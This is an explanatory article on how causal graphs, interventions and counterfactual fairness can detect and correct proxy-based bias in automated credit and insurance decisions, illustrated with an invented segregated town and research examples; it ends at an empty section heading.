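# Causal models as a defence against proxy-based bias in automated decisions

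## Automated decisions, stand-in variables and causal graphs

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a policy, a job interview or a visit from a fraud investigator. These models often rely on stand-in variables, called proxies, such as a postcode that tracks an applicant's race or a record of missed payments used in place of the ability to repay. When a proxy carries the effects of past discrimination, a model can pass them on without anyone intending it. One proposed defence is to use causal models, which state explicitly what causes what. Developers and auditors use them to examine what each variable stands for, and why it is correlated with race or sex, before letting it influence a decision. The question is whether this leads to fewer unfair decisions.

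### A lender's scoring model

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a US online platform that approves and prices unsecured personal loans with no human intervention. The model behind such a platform takes in *features*, which are facts about the applicant such as income or existing debts. Its developers train it on records of past loans. Each record has a *label*, the outcome the model should predict, which here is whether the borrower defaulted. Training means fitting a rule that turns features into a *score*, here an estimated probability of default. A *threshold* then turns the score into a decision, such as refusing every applicant who scores above 10%.

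The platform's variables are secret, so this example uses an invented lender. It works in a town with two racial groups of equal size, written A = 0 and A = 1, and two postcodes, west (P = 0) and east (P = 1). Because of housing segregation, 80% of group 1 lives in the east and 80% of group 0 lives in the west. The lender uses only one feature, the postcode. In its records, 7% of western borrowers and 15% of eastern borrowers defaulted, so with a default threshold of 10% it approves applicants from the west and refuses those from the east.

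A proxy can enter this system through its inputs or its output. The postcode is a *proxy feature* if it stands in for race. Race is the *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which the decision should not depend. Recorded default is a *proxy target* because the lender wants to know whether this person can repay on fair terms, and recorded default stands in for that.

The second kind of stand-in is easy to overlook because a default looks like a plain fact even when the lender contributed to it. Lenders choose the amount, duration and interest rate of a loan, and Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* that these terms affect whether the borrower repays. If a lender charged one group more in the past, its records may show extra defaults in that group which the higher prices helped cause. This kind of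 systematic error is called *label bias*. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) describe a parallel in policing, where analysts use arrest records as labels for crime. Districts with more police have more arrests, and a person with a clean record may simply not have been caught. In a well-known medical case, an algorithm used health spending in place of health need.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data affected fairness considerably more than underrepresenting the group did.

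### Blindness and its limits

The usual first defence is to leave the protected attribute out of the model's inputs. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, calls this *blindness*; Kusner and colleagues call it *fairness through unawareness*. It is appealing because anyone can verify it by reading the list of features, and because two applicants with identical files get identical scores. The Stanford MS&E 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes reading the list as the easiest check to do and the hardest to defend.

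US lending law also requires blindness. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor "shall not consider race, color, religion, national origin, or sex" in any aspect of a credit transaction. The current text, *Rules concerning evaluation of applications* from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers neutral-looking criteria only where they function as proxies that someone designed or applied with the intention of favouring or harming a protected group. This narrower rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The change reduces the legal risk under this regulation for lenders that are blind in good faith.

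The invented lender already makes decisions without seeing applicants' group, yet it approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that an address often makes it easy to predict someone's race fairly accurately. US auditors rely on this link when they estimate applicants' race from surname and geography. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) explains that they need estimates because lenders may not ask applicants their race, except for home mortgages and in a few other cases.

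Deleting the postcode would still leave other proxies for race. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that income, credit score and debt also correlate with race, and that lenders routinely use them because they predict repayment. How well such inputs reveal a protected attribute varies considerably, depending largely on which variables are included and how flexible the model is. In *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025), a classifier using transaction features that included neither age nor sex predicted age correctly 72% of the time and sex 60% of the time. If the sexes are about equal in number, the second figure is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Blattner and Nelson, in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), found that machine learning on credit-file data predicted minority status better than a simpler standard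 regression did. However, they also cite earlier work which concluded that the variables in typical credit scores do not act as proxies for race. The common claim that any model will reconstruct race from any inputs is therefore too strong.

Location is the most worrying input. Vilarino and Vicente (2020), in *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring*, built an experimental credit model on real Brazilian data that did not record race, then used census figures to show that location information had introduced racial bias. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) describes a language model for assessing mortgage applications that attributed credit problems to applicants based on their neighbourhood, although its prompt contained no credit information.

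Blindness can also err in a direction that few people expect. Within each postcode of the invented town, the groups have different recorded default rates:

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 5% | 7% |
| Group 1 | 15% | 17% |
| Blind score | 7% | 15% |

The blind score averages the risk of everyone who lives in a postcode. The lender therefore refuses a member of group 0 in the east, whose recorded risk is 7%, because the neighbours raise the average, but lends to a member of group 1 in the west, whose recorded risk is 15%. A lender that used race openly would refuse everyone in group 1, so on these figures the blind score gives group 1 more credit.

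Coots and colleagues found something similar in real loans. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained their own blind model on all of the platform's variables. That model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. Adding estimates of race and sex corrected both errors. By their calculation, it would also have cut approvals by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raised them by 1.5 points for women. The blind model therefore disadvantaged women and helped Black borrowers, at least if we take recorded default at face value.

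### Two criteria that look only at observed data

If reading the feature list settles so little, one alternative is to measure the decisions. Write D = 1 for an approval and Pr for probability. *Demographic parity* holds when both groups have the same approval rate:

Pr(D = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 1)

*Equalized odds* holds when the approval rates match among people with the same recorded outcome, so that the equation below is true both for those who repaid (Y = 0) and for those who defaulted (Y = 1):

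Pr(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)

The invented lender fails both criteria. Its approval rates for the two groups are 80% and 20% overall, about 80% and 20% among people who would repay, and 74% and 18% among people who would default.

Demographic parity and equalized odds differ in whether they rely on the label. Demographic parity does not use it, so label bias cannot corrupt the test. However, it also ignores real differences in ability to repay, and Loftus and colleagues observe that a decision-maker often has to treat otherwise similar people differently to achieve it. Equalized odds takes such differences into account, but any errors in the recorded labels carry over into the test. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that a model that predicts a biased label well can therefore appear to pass a fairness test, because the test has the same bias.

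*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a simulated bank whose repayment label was increasingly wrong. Most techniques that adjust a trained model's decisions afterwards failed to achieve any group criterion. Blindness and enforced demographic parity worked because neither depends on the recorded outcome. However, the simulation favoured blindness because its input feature was free of bias, unlike a postcode in a segregated town.

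Neither criterion identifies the cause of a gap. Within each postcode, group 1 defaults ten percentage points more often than group 0. This could be because prejudiced employers keep group 1's members out of steady work, or because the lender itself charged them more for years. Both explanations could produce identical counts of race, postcode, default and approval, but the remedies would be very different.

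### Graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

To tell such stories apart, someone has to write down claims about causes. The tools for this go back to the 1920s and the American biologist Sewall Wright, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* recounts; the version in most fairness research follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows state which variables directly cause which. The town needs three variables and three arrows:

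A → P, A → Y, P → Y

The arrow from race to postcode represents housing segregation. The arrow from postcode to default covers how living in the east affects a household's finances, for example through more expensive insurance. The direct arrow from race to recorded default (A to Y) covers every other route, including hiring and past loan terms.

*Structural equations* fill in the numbers. Each variable depends on its direct causes and on a background factor U, which gathers up everything about the person that the graph leaves out. Let the three background factors be independent, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

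- A = 1 if U_A < 0.5, otherwise 0
- P = 1 if U_P < 0.2 + 0.6A, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.05 + 0.02P + 0.10A, otherwise 0

Tschantz recommends reading such lines as one-way assignments, in which a change on the right alters the left but not the reverse. In the last line, everyone starts with a 5% risk of default, living in the east adds 2 percentage points, and belonging to group 1 adds 10. The equations reproduce all the figures given so far for the town.

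They also distinguish conditioning from intervention, which ordinary speech often blurs. *Conditioning* on P = 1 means looking only at people who live in the east. An *intervention*, written do(P = 1), means settling people in the east whatever their race. This replaces the second equation with P = 1, which removes the arrow from A to P. Half of the people settled there would then come from each group.

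| Default rate | West | East | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning: Pr(Y = 1 \| P = p) | 7% | 15% | 8 points |
| Intervention: Pr(Y = 1 \| do(P = p)) | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

Living in the east causes two points of extra risk, but the blind lender adds eight points to the risk scores of people who live there. The other six are the effect of race, which enters the score through the postcode. People who live in the east are more likely to belong to group 1, which would not be true if people were assigned there at random. Loftus and colleagues derive the same gap between causal effect and observed difference for linear equations. If Z causes both X and Y, and X also causes Y, then the mean of Y under do(X = x) depends only on the strength of the arrow from X to Y, while the observed mean at X = x depends on all three arrows. Tschantz notes an exception when an auditor fixes every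 input of a scoring model. Conditioning and intervention then give the same score, because no input remains to be inferred.

Interventions describe populations, whereas a *counterfactual* describes what would have happened to one person had one fact been different. For example, suppose a lender refused an applicant from group 1 who lives in the east. Would it have approved her had she belonged to group 0? Changing the race on her form cannot answer this, because a blind lender's form does not record race. The calculation has to follow the effects of changing her group, which Kusner and colleagues, following Pearl, do in three steps.

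1. Infer her background factors from what is known about her (*abduction*). She belongs to group 1 and lives in the east, so her U_P must lie below 0.8, and any value from 0 to 0.8 is equally likely.
2. Change the attribute (*action*). Replace the first equation with A = 0.
3. Recompute everything downstream (*prediction*). As a member of group 0 she would live in the east only if her U_P were below 0.2, and the chance of that is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%.

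She would therefore have had a 75% probability of living in the west, scoring 7% and receiving the loan. The first step raises her probability of living in the east to 25%, compared with 20% for a random resident whom an intervention placed in group 0. Her probability is higher because her actual address is mild evidence of circumstances that would have led her there anyway.

That precision depends on the exact form of the second equation, which no data can confirm. Suppose the equation worked differently for group 1, so that its members lived in the east when U_P was 0.2 or more, with the rule for group 0 unchanged. The shares would still be 80% and 20%, so no survey could detect the change. Nor could an experiment that assigned race by lottery, even if one were possible. But the refused applicant's U_P would now be at least 0.2, so she would certainly have lived in the west as a member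 of group 0, and the answer to her question would rise from 75% to 100%. Loftus and colleagues prove more generally that different structural equations can imply the same effect for every intervention but different answers about what would have happened to a particular person.

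## When an input counts as a proxy for a protected attribute

The postcode in the invented town seems an obvious proxy for race, yet writers who call an input a proxy mean different things by it. Some mean only that the input reveals race. Others mean that the model relies on it, or that the model relies on it because it reveals race. Tschantz surveyed these definitions and broke them down into seven elements. Four are simple relationships:

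- *Capacity*: the input can recreate the protected attribute, more or less accurately.
- *Use*: the input helps to determine the model's output.
- *Target unused*: the model does not use the protected attribute itself, which Tschantz calls the target.
- *Bottom-line impact*: the outputs correlate with the protected attribute.

The other three, which Tschantz calls second-order, state that one relationship brings about another:

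- *Consequential use*: using the input produces the bottom-line impact.
- *Capacity-induced use*: the model uses the input because the input reveals the attribute.
- *Substitution*: the model uses the input because it cannot use the attribute.

The lender refuses everyone in the east, while a home insurer in the same town charges more there because the river floods 4% of eastern homes each year, compared with 1% of western homes, regardless of who lives in them. A third firm keeps postcodes for sending letters, but its model gives them no weight.

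| | Lender refusing the east | Insurer pricing floods | Firm ignoring postcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Target unused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bottom-line impact | Yes | Yes | Depends on other inputs |
| Consequential use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capacity-induced use | Mostly | No | No |
| Substitution | Yes | No | No |

If the lender could see race, it would approve all of group 0 and refuse all of group 1, so the postcode would no longer change any decision. The insurer would still use the postcode, because knowing race as well as address would not improve its flood predictions. Yet the lender and the insurer match on the first five rows, so a definition based only on those rows must count the postcode as a proxy in both cases or in neither. If the insurer had to drop the postcode, it would lose information about flood risk. *Discrimination,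 artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, warns that withholding such variables often removes information that is justifiably relevant to the decision.

### How much an input reveals

An input's capacity to act as a proxy depends on which population the auditor examines. Tschantz imagines an input that is uncorrelated with race worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. If a company sells its hiring software worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it is unclear which correlation matters.

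Capacity also depends on the model's other inputs. The language people speak at home reveals much more about whether they are immigrants when the model also has their country of residence. For an extreme case, suppose race A and a coin flip B are each 0 or 1, and M is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match. Neither M nor B alone reveals anything about race, but together they reveal it exactly, so a reviewer who checks features one at a time would pass both. Real combinations are less exact. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* gives browsing history as an example of data that can jointly reveal a person's gender.

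An average correlation can also miss that a single feature is a proxy. Suppose a few members of a minority belong to a club that nobody else joins. Club membership correlates only weakly with being in the minority, but a flexible model could use it to single those few people out. Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, therefore proposes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that each feature be tested at its most revealing value or range. The test divides the share of the group with that value or range by the share of everyone else with it. For the eastern postcode, this ratio is 80% / 20%, or 4.

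Applying the same ratio to every group avoids requiring much stronger evidence for small groups. Suppose a firm instead called a feature a proxy when at least 95% of people within some range of its values belong to the group. A feature would reach that cut-off at a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but would need a ratio of about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so hardly anything would count as a proxy for a small minority. With a single ratio, the firm still has to pick the number, and Sharma reports that lenders lack concrete guidance from regulators. The test also checks each feature separately, so it would not flag M or B.

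Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, use a stricter definition, under which an input is a perfect proxy only if it predicts the protected attribute and the attribute predicts it. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a locker number reveals its user's sex, but sex does not reveal the locker number. The locker room is a perfect proxy, and a model could work it out from the number. They chose this definition because a model with enough inputs can usually predict any protected attribute from all of them combined, so under a one-way rule, most models would be judged to use a proxy.

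For imperfect proxies they measure the strength of the link on a scale from 0 to 1:

d(P, A) = 1 − [H(P | A) + H(A | P)] / H(P, A)

H is entropy, which measures the uncertainty about a variable in bits. H(P | A) is the uncertainty that remains about a resident's postcode after learning their race. In the invented town, both conditional entropies are 0.72 bits and the joint entropy is 1.72 bits, so d is about 0.16.

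Even a strict measure of capacity can misidentify an input as a proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which correlates with race. A model that uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia meets the conditions of both capacity and use, but it relies on the test for a biological reason, so it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race.

### What happens inside the model

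Any test based on capacity alone would fail the firm that ignores its postcodes. Datta and colleagues avoid this by also requiring influence, which means that changing the input while holding the others fixed must be able to change the output. They look for *proxy use*, a step in the model's calculation whose result is both a proxy for the attribute and influential. They measure influence by how often the decision would change if the step's result came from another person chosen at random. For the lender, swapping in a random resident's postcode changes the decision half the time.

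Because the search covers every intermediate calculation, it can catch a model that infers race from M and B. It can also catch deliberately disguised discrimination. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses postcodes to identify white applicants and offer them loans, then balances the racial totals by making offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. The final offers do not correlate with race, but an intermediate calculation does.

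In one test, researchers removed gender from a public dataset of about 48,000 people and trained a decision tree to predict high income, which they treated as approval for a loan. The tree's first question was about relationship status, with possible values including "husband" and "wife". Their repair algorithm kept that question but replaced a test of education deeper in the tree with a constant. This reduced the influence of relationship status enough to bring the model within the chosen limits. Whether the repaired model is acceptable depends on where those limits were set.

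The method needs access to the model's code, and Datta and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. They list four reasonable requirements for a definition of proxy use:

1. If race is an input that affects the output, the model uses race.
2. Replacing race with a perfect predictor of race does not change the verdict.
3. Adding an input that the model ignores does not change the verdict.
4. If the inputs are independent of race, the model does not use race.

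No definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet all four requirements. For example, a model could take M, B and race as inputs and output 1 when M and race differ. Race affects the output, so the model uses race. If we replace race with a calculation that predicts it perfectly, namely whether M and B differ, the model still uses race by the second requirement. But its output now always equals B, so M makes no difference and the third requirement lets us drop it. The only remaining input is B, a coin flip, so by the fourth requirement the model does not use race, which contradicts the earlier result.

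Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by examining how the program is written, so two programs with identical outputs can receive different verdicts. They concede that a developer could deliberately evade the test. Their implementation can also miss a proxy spread over many terms that each have only a weak influence.

The measurements also can't distinguish the lender from the insurer, because both rely on the same postcode with the same link to race, and swapping postcodes changes the insurer's price half the time as well. Datta and colleagues leave that judgement to a "normative oracle", in practice a person who decides whether a given proxy use is acceptable. In a Japanese credit dataset, for example, their decision tree first split applicants by whether they were jobless. Joblessness correlated weakly with gender, but a bank might well be able to justify using it.

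### Why the input is useful

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) counts a neutral practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if the practice is useful to the firm at least partly because of that unequal effect. This is Tschantz's capacity-induced use. The definition covers firms that once refused to serve mainly African American neighbourhoods as a covert way of turning away Black customers, as well as a firm that has no such aim and knows only that a variable predicts well.

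Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer added each applicant's genetic risk to the model, but would probably predict them as well as before if it added race instead. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic risk but not for race, even if the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers.

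The same check gives different results for the two firms in the invented town. Eastern borrowers default 8 percentage points more often than western ones, but only 2 points more often within each racial group, so three quarters of the postcode's predictive value to the lender comes from race. Controlling for race would not change the difference in flood risk.

Sharma cites a US Federal Reserve definition under which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome *only* through its association with the group. The lender's postcode would not be a proxy under that rule, because of the remaining 2 points, but it would be under Prince and Schwarcz's "at least in part". Sharma objects that the Federal Reserve's test makes a feature's status depend on the prediction task. That is inconvenient for a bank that wants a single list of forbidden features, but it seems right for the postcode, which is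 a proxy for race when it predicts default and not when it predicts floods.

Prince and Schwarcz also distinguish three reasons why a protected attribute might predict an outcome, each with a different remedy. In *causal* proxy discrimination, the attribute itself produces the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. More data will not help, because a model without the test result will predict from family history or visits to a support group's website. In *opaque* proxy discrimination, the attribute stands in for something firms cannot yet measure well. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully, and devices that record sudden braking may eventually make sex unnecessary. In *indirect* proxy discrimination, the missing fact is easy to measure, so the remedy is to record it. For example, if a job requires height and the data omit it,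 a model may use shopping habits to infer sex and sex to infer height.

They expect bans on obvious proxies to fail in the causal and opaque cases, because the model will find less obvious ones. The mixed results from financial data suggest that it will not always find them.

Controlling for the attribute can also fail as a check. Tschantz considers two inputs that are exact copies of each other. Ridge regression, a common method that favours small weights, gives a weight of 1 to either copy alone but 0.5 to each when both are included. An auditor will therefore conclude that whichever copy they start with is a proxy for the other. The check also requires data on the protected attribute, which many lenders may not collect.

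### Intervening on the proxy

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) defines a proxy as any variable downstream of the protected attribute in a causal graph that someone chooses to label as one. This definition excludes some ordinary examples of proxies. Tschantz mentions an employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical costs and therefore asks applicants to collect shopping carts. Willingness to do so reveals good health, but it is not an effect of low medical costs, because good health causes both.

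Once someone has labelled the proxy, the test is whether setting it from outside would change the model's output R. There is no proxy discrimination if, for every pair of values p and p′,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The outer P means probability and the inner P is the proxy. Observed default rates overstated the effect of living in the east, but such rates can also hide an effect completely. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes an invented school system that fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of those with strong ones. The equal rates are misleading because a school's location affects both its classes and its firing decisions. If every teacher had a weak class, 13% would be fired, compared with 4.4% if every class were strong.

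Kilbertus and colleagues work through a linear case that explains why deleting a proxy can fail. Let P be a deprivation score for an applicant's neighbourhood and X the applicant's debts. Race affects both, and living in a deprived area raises debts, perhaps because insurance costs more there. The lender computes a risk score R:

X = aA + 0.5P + N

R = cP + 2X

Here a is the strength of the arrow from race to debt, N is everything else that affects debt, and c is the weight the lender gives to the neighbourhood itself. To find the neighbourhood's total influence, set P = p and substitute the first equation into the second:

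R = cp + 2(aA + 0.5p + N) = (c + 1)p + 2aA + 2N

The intervention cuts the arrow from race to neighbourhood, so A and N have the same distribution whatever p is. The neighbourhood's total influence on the score is therefore c + 1. Deleting P from the model means setting c = 0, which leaves an influence of 1 because each extra point of deprivation still adds a point of risk by raising debt. Removing the influence requires c = −1, so the lender has to keep P in the model. The score then becomes 2(X − 0.5P), which subtracts the part of the debt that the neighbourhood caused.

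The correction works only if 0.5 is the causal effect. Suppose a = 1 and P equals A plus independent noise with the same variance as A. An ordinary regression of debt on neighbourhood would then give a slope of 1, because race raises both. A lender that used this slope would set c = −2 and get a total influence of −1, an error as large as the one from deletion but in the opposite direction.

Deleting a proxy is enough when no directed path runs from it to any other feature. An applicant's first name might meet this condition, but not if employers have rejected people because of their names. In that case name affects income, and a model that uses income will still carry the name's influence. Likewise, the firm that ignores its postcodes may not remove their influence if it uses debt. By Datta and colleagues' measure, the postcode itself would have no influence, although debt could count as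 a proxy in its own right.

The term 2aA remains after the correction, so race still affects the score through debt. The criterion permits this because the effect does not pass through the neighbourhood. Kilbertus and colleagues call this viewpoint benevolent because it allows every influence of the attribute except those that pass through a proxy. They contrast it with a sceptical viewpoint, which allows only influences that pass through variables people have accepted as fair. On its own, the benevolent criterion would even allow a lender to read race from the form, provided the lender ignored the neighbourhood.

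Testing a model by intervening on a labelled proxy can also miss two inputs that look harmless separately but together reveal race. Suppose a model outputs 1 when inputs M and B differ, which makes its output identical to race. If only M is labelled as a proxy, setting it to 0 or 1 makes the output depend on a coin flip, so its distribution is the same either way. The model passes unless someone treats M and B as a single proxy and intervenes on both.

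The criterion can be too strict for the flood insurer. If someone labels the postcode a proxy, the insurer fails the criterion. Replacing the postcode with a surveyor's estimate of flood depth would not help, because living in the east also causes a higher estimate. The result depends on the choice of label, and the equation cannot show whether that choice was right.

### Proxies in a single decision

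*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses logic to determine whether a proxy decided an individual applicant's case, which a test that compares distributions cannot show. It starts from an *abductive explanation*, a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision regardless of their other features. It then adds *background knowledge*, rules that all real people satisfy. An explanation is a factor of proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected attribute but, given these rules, could apply only to people with the same value of that attribute.

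Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a man whom a small neural network trained on German credit data classed as a good risk. The explanation for the decision consisted of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his being single, and his wanting credit for a car. Gender was not part of it, but the dataset contained no single woman seeking credit for a car, so the explanation could apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien therefore class the decision as biased.

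Changing only Yahya's recorded gender would not establish whether the model is biased, because the result would be a person who cannot exist under the rules. Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever the rules allow a proxy, two models can give the same decision for every person who can exist under the rules, yet one counts as biased and the other as unbiased under this test, only because they treat impossible people differently.

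They then ask a separate question, whether Yahya was treated unfairly. They match his explanation to one for women with the same age, savings and loan length but a different marital status. The model classed these women as good risks too, so the decision counts as fair despite the proxy. This conclusion depends on correct matching, and someone has to decide which man corresponds to which woman.

The example is a proof of concept, and its rule is true only of the dataset. Single women do buy cars on credit, and one such record would disprove the rule. The definition is also very narrow because it requires certainty. In the invented town, the postcode the lender uses would not count as a proxy for race, because one in five eastern residents belongs to group 0.

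## Counterfactual fairness: would the decision change if the person's group were different?

The invented lender refused an eastern applicant from group 1 who would have had a 75% chance of approval as a member of group 0. Kusner and colleagues treat that difference as the unfairness itself, so their criterion does not need anyone to label the postcode a proxy. Write X for a person's features other than the protected attribute, and Ŷ_a for the output a model would give that person as a member of group a. The model is *counterfactually fair* if, for every person with features x in group a,

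Pr(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ_a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other group a′. Both sides describe the same person, whose actual features and group stand to the right of the bar. The left side is the probability that the model outputs y for them as they are. The right side is the probability that it would have done so had they belonged to group a′, with the effects of that change carried through to their other features. The definition uses probabilities because a person's file rarely settles their background factors. For the refused applicant, approval has a probability of 0 on the left and 0.75 on the right, so the lender fails.

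A simpler rule would require only that the average approval rate be the same if everyone belonged to group 0 as if everyone belonged to group 1. Kusner and colleagues reject this because a lender could pass by treating half of the people much worse for belonging to group 1 and the other half much better. They also mention a stricter version that requires the output itself to stay the same, not just its probability. The two versions differ only when the random draw is separate for each group, for example if a lender held a separate lottery for each group with the same odds.

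### The red car

Kusner and colleagues' main example is a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. The causal graph is A → X ← U → Y, where A is racial group, X is how red the car is, U is aggressiveness, which the insurer cannot see, and Y is accident risk.

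To put numbers on this, let A be 0 or 1 with equal odds, and let U have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups:

X = A + U

Y = U

An insurer that ignores race regresses risk (Y) on car colour (X) alone. The slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, or 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, and the prediction is 0.8(X − 0.5). The average of X is 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0, so the average predictions are 0.4 and −0.4. The insurer therefore charges as if the groups' average risk differed by 0.8, although it is equal. If the insurer adds race (A) to the regression, the prediction becomes X − A, which is exactly U, and the gap disappears.

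For one driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5, the abduction step gives U = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The action step sets A to 0. The prediction step recomputes the car colour X as 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and feeds it to each model.

| | As a member of group 1 (actual) | As a member of group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Car colour, X | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Blind score, 0.8(X − 0.5) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Score using race, X − A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the blind score is unfair to this driver. But using race means that two people with equally red cars now get different scores. A driver from group 0 with X = 1.5 must have U = 1.5, so he scores 1.5 while she scores 0.5. Both scores are accurate, although a blind score would have to be the same for both drivers.

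*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) discusses a similar case of two college applicants with the same grades, one of whom has a disability that limits how long she can study. Suppose the disability never raises anyone's grades. Her grades would be at least as high as his if neither had the disability, and his would be no higher than hers if both had it. Any score that rises with an applicant's grades in both scenarios therefore ranks her at least as high as him.

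Adding race to a regression does not always make its predictions counterfactually fair. It works in the red car example because true risk does not depend on race. In Kusner and colleagues' policing example, the neighbourhood X affects the number of arrests Y. If Y = U + 0.5X, a regression on X and race A predicts 1.5X − A. Someone with A = 1 and X = 1.5 scores 1.25, but would have scored 0.75 in group 0. The best prediction from U alone is 1.5U + 0.25, which gives this person 1 in either group.

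### Safe inputs and the learning algorithm

Basing the score on U works because any model that uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute A is counterfactually fair. A variable is a *descendant* of A if a path of arrows leads from A to it. Changing A alters only A and its descendants, so a score computed from non-descendants stays the same. A model that uses descendants can also be counterfactually fair. For example, X − A uses the descendant X, but the two effects of race on the score cancel.

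The lemma depends on which attributes someone chooses to protect. If the list includes a person's race but not their mother's, the mother's race is a non-descendant of the protected attribute, so a model may use it. Kusner and colleagues reply that the list is at fault, because it should normally include the causes of a protected attribute. Silva, one of Kusner's co-authors, adds that the definition does not require this and that the choice is a value judgement.

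Few recorded features escape the influence of race or sex, so a developer usually has to infer some safe inputs. Kusner and colleagues' algorithm does this with a causal model that the developer supplies:

1. For each person in the training data, draw many plausible values of U, given that person's features and group.
2. Make one copy of the person's record for each draw.
3. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the drawn values of U and any observed non-descendants.
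4. For a new applicant, draw values of U in the same way and average the resulting predictions.

The first and last steps need the person's race or sex, which a blind lender does not use.

The averaging can also undo the fairness. In the invented town, people whose background factor U_P is below 0.2 live in the east whatever their group, and people for whom it is 0.8 or more live in the west. Those in between live in the east only if they belong to group 1. Fitting default to U_P gives risks of 12%, 10% and 11% respectively. But the lender sees only race and postcode, so it has to average over the values of U_P that remain possible:

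| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 10.75% | 12% |
| Group 1 | 10% | 11.25% |

With a threshold of 11%, this lender would refuse everyone in the east and approve everyone in the west, just as the blind lender does. Using a single random draw for each applicant would keep the score counterfactually fair, but some decisions would then depend on chance. This problem does not arise when the file determines U, as it does in the red car example.

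### Predicting law school grades

Kusner and colleagues tried their approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average from their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the entrance exam, the LSAT. The researchers believed that race and sex affect all three, so no observed feature was a safe input, and they built two fair models with different assumptions.

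One assumes that a hidden variable K, "knowledge", raises all three results and is independent of race R and sex S. For GPA the equation is

GPA = b + w₁K + w₂R + w₃S + noise

with similar equations for the exam and the first-year average. The algorithm infers K for each student and predicts from K alone. The other model does not name a hidden cause. It regresses GPA and LSAT on race and sex, keeps the *residuals*, which are the parts of each score that race and sex do not explain, and predicts from those.

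| Model | Inputs | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Blind | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, hidden knowledge | Inferred K | 0.929 |
| Fair, residuals | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The error, measured as the root mean squared difference from the actual first-year average, is about 6% higher for the knowledge model and 5% higher for the residual model than for the full model. It is unclear how much of this increase is a real drawback, because the researchers consider first-year grades biased too, and a fair model's predictions should differ from biased grades.

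To test for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the knowledge model was true and used it to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions, and the blind model's somewhat less. Changing sex, which had only a weak effect on GPA and LSAT in the fitted model, made little difference to either model's predictions. The test shows that both models are unfair if the knowledge model is right, but it can't show that knowledge, as the model defines it, exists or is independent of race. Kusner and colleagues treat checking the causal model as a separate task.

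### The dispute over demographic parity

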